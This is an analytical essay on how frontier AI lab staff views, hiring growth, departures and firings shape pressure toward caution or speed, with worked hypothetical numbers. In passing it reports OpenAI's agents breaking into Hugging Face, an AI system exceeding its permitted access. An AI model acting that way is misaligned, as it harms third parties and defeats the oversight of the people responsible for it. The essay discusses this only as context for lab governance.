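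Some critics concluded that the staff had never held the Charter's view. OpenAI had said that its first duty was to humanity and that others could fulfill its mission. When a director applied this idea to the company itself, nearly all the employees signed a letter that treated it as outrageous. In these critics' view, OpenAI had hired people who were excited about building AGI and being paid well for it.

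This goes too far. The Charter describes a narrow case in which a careful rival is about to succeed, and it doesn't make the company's destruction acceptable whenever a director thinks so. Nobody claimed in November 2023 that such a rival was about to succeed. The directors' brief talks with Anthropic about a merger came closest to that case. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a lawyer asks Sutskever why he opposed the merger, and he answers, "I just didn't want to," which isn't much of an argument from the mission. But most employees probably knew nothing about the talks when they signed, so their signatures don't show what they thought about helping Anthropic.

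Employees can also share a board's purpose and distrust the board. A nurse who believes in her hospital's mission may still revolt against trustees who seem ready to close it and won't explain why. In the text Neowin reprinted, the signers accused the directors of lacking "care for our mission and employees." Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about losing his equity that weekend. He wasn't a neutral witness, since he had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But he had also just risked his position there by voting to fire its chief executive.

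Toner denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work. If she is right, the two sides may have disagreed about whether the mission could survive without the company, rather than about speed. Most of the staff seem to have thought it couldn't, or at least were willing to sign a letter that assumed so. People who think this way can support many safety measures, but they will probably resist one that endangers their employer, and will feel that they are defending the mission by resisting it.

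### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

If belief in the mission makes staff more cautious, the effect should be clearest at Anthropic. The company has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, and its leaders and staff mostly agree about the dangers of AI.

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 (Huamani, 2026). According to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and had moved partly because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

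Coxon accused both companies of racing irresponsibly but explained their behavior differently. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, in his account, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, Anthropic's employees are racing because they believe in the mission, and they have accepted the premises of the second chain, including the one about how dangerous the technology is.

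Coxon's account is useful because few people have done the same job at both companies, but four months is a short time to judge a workforce of thousands. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race might in future "skip steps in the oversight process". He thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

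Three colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

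The third, Samuel Marks, leads a team working on oversight of AI systems. He wrote that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible companies would otherwise win. He also wrote that "many AI developer staff desperately want to slow down", and that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. If he is right about senior employees, that counts against the expectation that ordinary staff would restrain reckless bosses.

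The three endorsed Coxon's description of the danger, but none of them left as he did. Marks said he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make extinction less likely. Hubinger wrote that the company was "trying its best", in the post Newport quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Coxon had worked on making models more capable, while the three worked on making them safer, so it was easier for them to think that staying in their jobs was better for the world.

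In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a commitment to unilateral restraint in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models, according to TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The delay Anthropic announced in November was a small step back towards such restraint. Management made both decisions, so they don't show what staff would have chosen.

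### What lab employees say they want

No representative survey has asked lab employees whether they want to slow down. The best substitute is the personal comments under *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter. They are more detailed than survey answers but come only from people who had already signed. The letter displayed 76 comments when it had 1,171 signers, so only about one signer in 15 had written one.

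Many of the commenters fear the technology and want everyone to act together. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google who has spent three years evaluating what AI can do, called the recent pace a shock and wanted "much, much better coordination". John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

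OpenAI employees differ about how much restraint they might want. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI, thought an internationally coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development" might soon be urgent. In a statement collected by Mowshowitz, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. The employee who posts as viemccoy promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever" and told followers who favor faster progress that they were all on the same side against death and disease.

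Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, described once wishing that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now "kind of" wishing they were harder. An employee who feels this way might welcome a slowdown but still spend each working day looking for the next improvement.

Surveys of the wider field don't settle the question. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Most respondents probably didn't work at a frontier lab. An estimate of danger also doesn't determine what someone wants to do about it. Hubinger's estimate is at least twice the survey figure, and he still works at Anthropic.

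Marks claims that many staff desperately want to slow down. He is well placed to know, but he leads a safety team and presumably talks mostly to people who share his worries. "Many" could also mean a small minority. A tenth of Anthropic's staff would be more than 500 people, which would make a long list of signatures but only 10% of the votes if all staff voted.

A useful survey would sample every department and keep answers anonymous. It would ask separately about a slowdown at the respondent's own company and one that bound all the leading labs, because an employee who wants only a coordinated slowdown could answer either yes or no to a single question about a slowdown. It would also specify how long the slowdown would last, since six weeks and two years are very different requests.

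### When mission belief favors caution

Belief in the mission should push staff towards caution most reliably when a slowdown would also bind rivals, because a careful lab could then slow down without giving the lead to a careless one. The signers' comments and the new principles Altman wrote for OpenAI are consistent with this.

Visible danger also encourages caution. Before the summer of 2026, an employee who believed her lab was the safest could treat catastrophe as something other companies might cause. That was harder after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. Coxon thought such "warning shots" had made agreements between American labs more viable. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that Altman suggested a joint slowdown in September, after such incidents and warnings from researchers who had quit.

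The effect of a scare may not last long. Ten days after Heath reported OpenAI's summer training pause, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, it told reporters. OpenAI may have fixed enough to justify the new training run, but someone who wanted a long slowdown would have been disappointed.

Visible danger can also make staff favor speed if the accident happens at another company. An Anthropic employee who read about the Hugging Face attack could conclude that everyone should slow down, or that it was now even more important for Anthropic to beat OpenAI. She would find it harder to conclude that Anthropic should race if the accident had happened at Anthropic, or if an agreement with OpenAI had already been proposed.

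Belief in the mission is least likely to make staff cautious when their company would have to slow down alone for a long time. If Anthropic's leaders proposed to stop training for a year while OpenAI carried on, some of the strongest objections might come from employees who joined to make AI safe.

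## How does the make-up of the workforce affect the direction?

Some employees joined frontier labs to make AI safe, but many more joined to build products, sell them or run the payroll. The mix has changed a lot since 2023, mainly because the labs have hired so many people.

### From 770 employees to several thousand

OpenAI had about 770 employees when they rallied behind Altman in November 2023. By early 2026 it had about 4,500, and in March the Financial Times reported that it planned to employ 8,000 by the end of the year. The real headcount in July was probably between 4,500 and 8,000, although LinkedIn's unreliable count that month was 10,473.

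Anthropic started smaller and grew faster. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) reports that it went from 85 employees to 300 in a single early year. Dividing its revenue by its revenue per employee gives a rough estimate of its current size. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts revenue per employee at $6.6 million over the twelve months to September. Revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. Revenue for those nine months alone implies about 5,000 employees, and including the last quarter of 2025 would raise the estimate somewhat.

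This fits the estimate of roughly 5,300 at the time of the stock-market listing and is close to LinkedIn's July count of 5,567. LinkedIn therefore seems to have overstated OpenAI's size much more than Anthropic's, so the two companies' signing rates for the pacing letter were probably closer than those calculated from its counts.

Google DeepMind's size is less clear. LinkedIn's July figure was 10,219, and the unions' figures cover only its London staff.

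There is no reliable public count of how many people at these companies do research, safety work, product development or sales. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, reported that hundreds of people had joined OpenAI since late 2022, often from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier employees had come from AI research or safety. "Many dozens" still worked on safety in May 2024. The commercial hiring has continued. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, describes how OpenAI, in a push to sell to large businesses, recruited ServiceNow's head of marketing and a Google Cloud executive who managed sales partners.

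Nobody has surveyed commercial staff about whether they want speed. A salesperson on commission loses money if a model comes out late, but she may be as frightened of AI as anyone else. Most of the open dissent of 2026 came from researchers. Other staff may have disagreed with them, or may have kept quiet because they knew they were easier to replace.

Most of OpenAI's employees are also relatively new. Even if all of the 770 had stayed, they would have made up only 17 percent of its 4,500 employees early in 2026. The rest joined after the staff had brought Altman back and most of the old board had gone, and people appalled by that outcome were presumably less likely to apply.

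### Leaving instead of speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the distinction between exit (leaving an organization) and voice (complaining from within) in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He argued that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about an organization's failings, and would complain the loudest if they stayed, are often the first to leave. When a public school gets worse, for example, the most demanding parents move their children to a private one instead of fighting to improve it. Loyalty slows this down by keeping some unhappy people inside long enough to complain.

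Selection by exit is the change in a workforce's average view when people with one view leave more often than others. Suppose lab A has 1,000 employees, 300 of them cautious, and lab B has 500, 250 of them cautious. Then 100 people move from A to B.

| | Cautious share at lab A | Cautious share at lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 30% | 50% |
| After it, if all 100 are cautious | 22% | 58% |
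| After it, if 45 of the 100 are cautious | 28% | 49% |

If everyone who moves from lab A to lab B is cautious, lab A becomes less cautious and lab B more so. If only 45 of them are, both labs become less cautious on average, although nobody has changed their mind, because the movers are more cautious than lab A's staff but less cautious than lab B's. So a safety-minded lab doesn't automatically become more cautious by hiring from a less careful rival. Engineers who move to Anthropic partly for its reputation for caution and partly for its shares could make its staff less cautious on average.

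In every row, the two labs together employ 550 cautious people. Moving between labs changes where these people can speak up, but the industry loses them only if they stop working at labs altogether.

### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

At least seven OpenAI employees who worked on AGI safety, including Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo, left in about the six months after the board crisis, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. Sources told Vox that staff had lost trust in Altman. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August.

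Kokotajlo couldn't speak for everyone who resigned, but he suspected that they shared his belief that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. If he was right, raising concerns inside the company had become less effective, and Hirschman's theory would predict that more people would leave.

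Not all of the seven chose to leave. Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, a reasoning researcher who had also spent time on the safety team. A dismissal affects the average view in the same way as a resignation, but the employer chooses who leaves.

The moves to Anthropic fit the theory only partly. Leike fits it well, since he joined Anthropic after complaining on his way out of OpenAI that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, quotes his wish "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work, but also his confidence that OpenAI would thrive without him. He has since moved to Thinking Machines,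 so any caution he brought to Anthropic didn't stay there long. Sutskever started his own company. The sorting also began well before 2024, as Goldman notes that OpenAI employees with safety concerns founded Anthropic.

These departures probably changed the average view at OpenAI very little. Suppose a company of 1,500 has 60 safety researchers, all cautious, and 10 percent of the other 1,440 employees are cautious too. If half the safety researchers leave, the cautious share of the company falls from 13.6 to 11.8 percent. The result of a staff ballot would hardly change, but the company would have lost half the people who understand the dangers best, know one another, and would be likely to draft a letter.

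Hiring probably changed OpenAI more than the departures did. Suppose 30 percent of the 770 employees of 2023 were cautious, 100 of those cautious employees left, and only 10 percent of the 3,830 people who joined by early 2026 were cautious. The cautious share would have fallen from 30 to 11 percent, or to 13 percent if nobody had left. These percentages are invented, but most of OpenAI's staff are recent hires, whatever their views, because the company grew almost sixfold in little more than two years.

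Some of those hires were very cautious. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, all joined after the departures of 2024. Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic, while the usual story covers only moves the other way. Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI security institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for misbehavior. Their arrival and the hundreds of OpenAI signatures on the pacing letter show that the company still had cautious staff after the 2024 departures.

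Managers can also change how much influence cautious staff have without anyone leaving. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes how OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team. CTech reports that existing groups took over the team's work on cybersecurity, biology and other dangers. Greg Brockman said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". He may be right about the engineering, since safety specialists who sit with the people building a model can spot problems early. But they will also find it harder to organize a complaint there than in a team that shares their worries.

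### The dismissals of October 2026

The three firings became public on October 1, 2026. OpenAI first said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). After the three published a letter about their treatment, the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

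The researchers gave three different accounts. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator it brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but he wrote that "talking to METR was my job."

Wang said OpenAI's complaint was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked. Korbak and colleagues add that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

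Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly found the researchers' disappearing messages by checking their personal phones. The chats were with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research.

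Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has shown no evidence and the researchers have reputations to defend. The two accounts may also overlap more than either side admits. The researchers say OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, an employee could have broken a rule without knowing it, and managers would have had a lot of freedom in deciding whom to punish.

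Safety researchers who work with outside evaluators have to share information outside the company, which most engineers never do. Strict confidentiality rules will catch them more often, even if the people enforcing the rules have nothing against safety. That could explain why OpenAI's leak cases in both 2024 and 2026 involved people with ties to its safety teams. The effect on the workforce would be the same as if the company had targeted them for their views.

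The three said the firings had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang warned those colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Their letter appeared about a week after they lost their jobs, so they were presumably relying on what friends inside had told them. No one has measured the fear independently, and doing so would be hard because frightened employees are the least likely to talk to a journalist.

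If the claim is true, it matters far more than the loss of three people. Dismissing three people barely changes the average view among several thousand employees. But if the dismissals persuade 100 others to keep quiet, the company stops hearing from more than thirty times as many people as it dismissed. Some of those 100 may also leave, since they can no longer safely complain.

### The same staff, by letter and by ballot

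Staff with the same opinions can appear to push for restraint or for speed, depending on how they organize. In a hypothetical company with 5,000 employees, 500 (10%) strongly want restraint, 2,500 (50%) mildly prefer speed, and the remaining 2,000 don't care either way.

An open letter for restraint could collect 500 signatures. The 2,500 employees who favor speed wouldn't write their own letter, because they already have the speed they want. Voting in a secret ballot is much easier than signing an open letter. If everyone with an opinion voted, speed would win by five to one.

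| Method | For restraint | For speed |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | 500 | 0 |
| Ballot in which the indifferent abstain | 500 | 2,500 |
| Ballot in which the indifferent follow leaders who want speed | 500 | 4,500 |
| Ballot in which the indifferent follow leaders who want restraint | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Ballot with low turnout among those who prefer speed | 450 | 375 |

Leaders can turn a five-to-one defeat for restraint into a tie by recommending restraint to people who don't mind. Turnout also matters. The last row assumes that 90 percent of the employees who want restraint vote, but only 15 percent of the larger group who mildly prefer speed. Restraint wins as long as turnout in that larger group stays below 18 percent.

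The ballot and the letter can both mislead. If each of the 500 cares ten times as much as each of the 2,500, the total strength of feeling is two to one for restraint, and a ballot doesn't measure that. A letter makes the stronger feeling visible, but it leaves out the 2,500 people who would have voted the other way. A reader who sees 500 names and no opposing letter can't tell this company from one in which the other 4,500 employees quietly agree with the signers.

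Staff at frontier labs have mostly expressed their views through letters, so the public knows far more about their strong opinions than about their average ones. A ballot could show the average opinion, but the one expected at Google DeepMind will be on union recognition, not the pace of AI.

Anthropic's Class E stock could lead to more employee votes. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes those votes as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, so staff shouldn't expect to vote on when to release the next model.

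Still, employees' votes could help the founders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the trustees tried to impose a slowdown that the founders opposed, and the issue went to staff with the same views as those in the invented company, employees would side with the founders five to one. The case for giving employees a say therefore depends partly on which employees will cast most of the votes after several more years of hiring.

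### When a few researchers count for more than their number

Now suppose 50 of the 5,000 employees do work that nobody else could take over for months. Twenty of them strongly want restraint, and the leaders believe they would resign over a reckless launch. Those 20 people, 0.4 percent of the staff, could stop a launch that most of their colleagues would have voted for. The researchers who mildly prefer speed can't make a comparable threat, because nobody believes they would quit over a six-week delay.

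Strong feelings therefore matter here, as they do in a letter, but only when held by people whom leaders would find hard to ignore. Leaders could more easily ignore 500 signatures from recruiters and junior engineers than a private warning from those 20.

Curi describes "a small cadre of elite AI researchers" and thinks some of them have already become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in setting the terms of the safety debate. It helps that the labs let their top researchers post their views about the AI race on X with few restrictions. If Samuel Marks is right that senior employees at AI developers worry more than junior ones, this kind of influence will favor caution more than a staff ballot would.

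But the cautious researchers may not be the ones who are hard to replace. A lab suffers most when it loses someone who improves its models. A safety researcher's departure embarrasses the company, but a launch can usually go ahead unless the company's own rules require that person's approval. OpenAI evidently thought it could manage without the researcher who dealt with its outside investigators. A capabilities researcher can do more to delay a launch by resigning, though she may then join a rival and speed up its work.

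Top scientists' leverage can also favor speed. In November 2023, Jakub Pachocki resigned from OpenAI within hours of Altman's firing. His resignation helped show the board that it couldn't keep its best scientists without Altman, and so helped restore an ambitious chief executive. By September 2026, Pachocki was supporting a slower pace as chief scientist, arguing in public that labs couldn't keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A forecast that depends on 50 people can fail if a handful of them change their minds or jobs, whereas the average view of 5,000 employees changes slowly.

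### Why did so few xAI employees sign?

Few employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the July 2026 letter on pacing. Only 18 of the launch-day signers worked outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and not all of those 18 were at xAI.

One explanation is that xAI's employees care less about restraint. Researchers who wanted to work at a cautious lab could have applied elsewhere, and those who became worried after joining xAI could have left for one. This is a reasonable guess, but the letter isn't enough to confirm it.

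The organizers may have known few people at xAI. If half the people they approached at each lab signed, approaching 20 at xAI would produce only 10 signatures, even if its staff held the same views as OpenAI's. Letters like this spread through friends and former colleagues, and support for the July letter was strongest at two companies whose staff have moved back and forth for years.

Fear of the employer could also explain some of the gap. The letter allowed anonymous signatures, but an anonymous signer still had to trust the organizers. Staff at Meta signed despite their chief executive's hostility, but their chief scientist had signed too, which must have made signing feel safer.

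Some current or former xAI employees joined the 2024 statement supporting SB 1047, which is slight evidence that the company's staff weren't always indifferent to safety. However, they were agreeing with Musk, and the workforce may have changed since.

Whatever the reason, the gap is a problem for any plan that depends on staff at every lab. A conditional pledge to stop work would fail if organizers could find only ten signers at xAI, even if hundreds of others there would have signed if asked.
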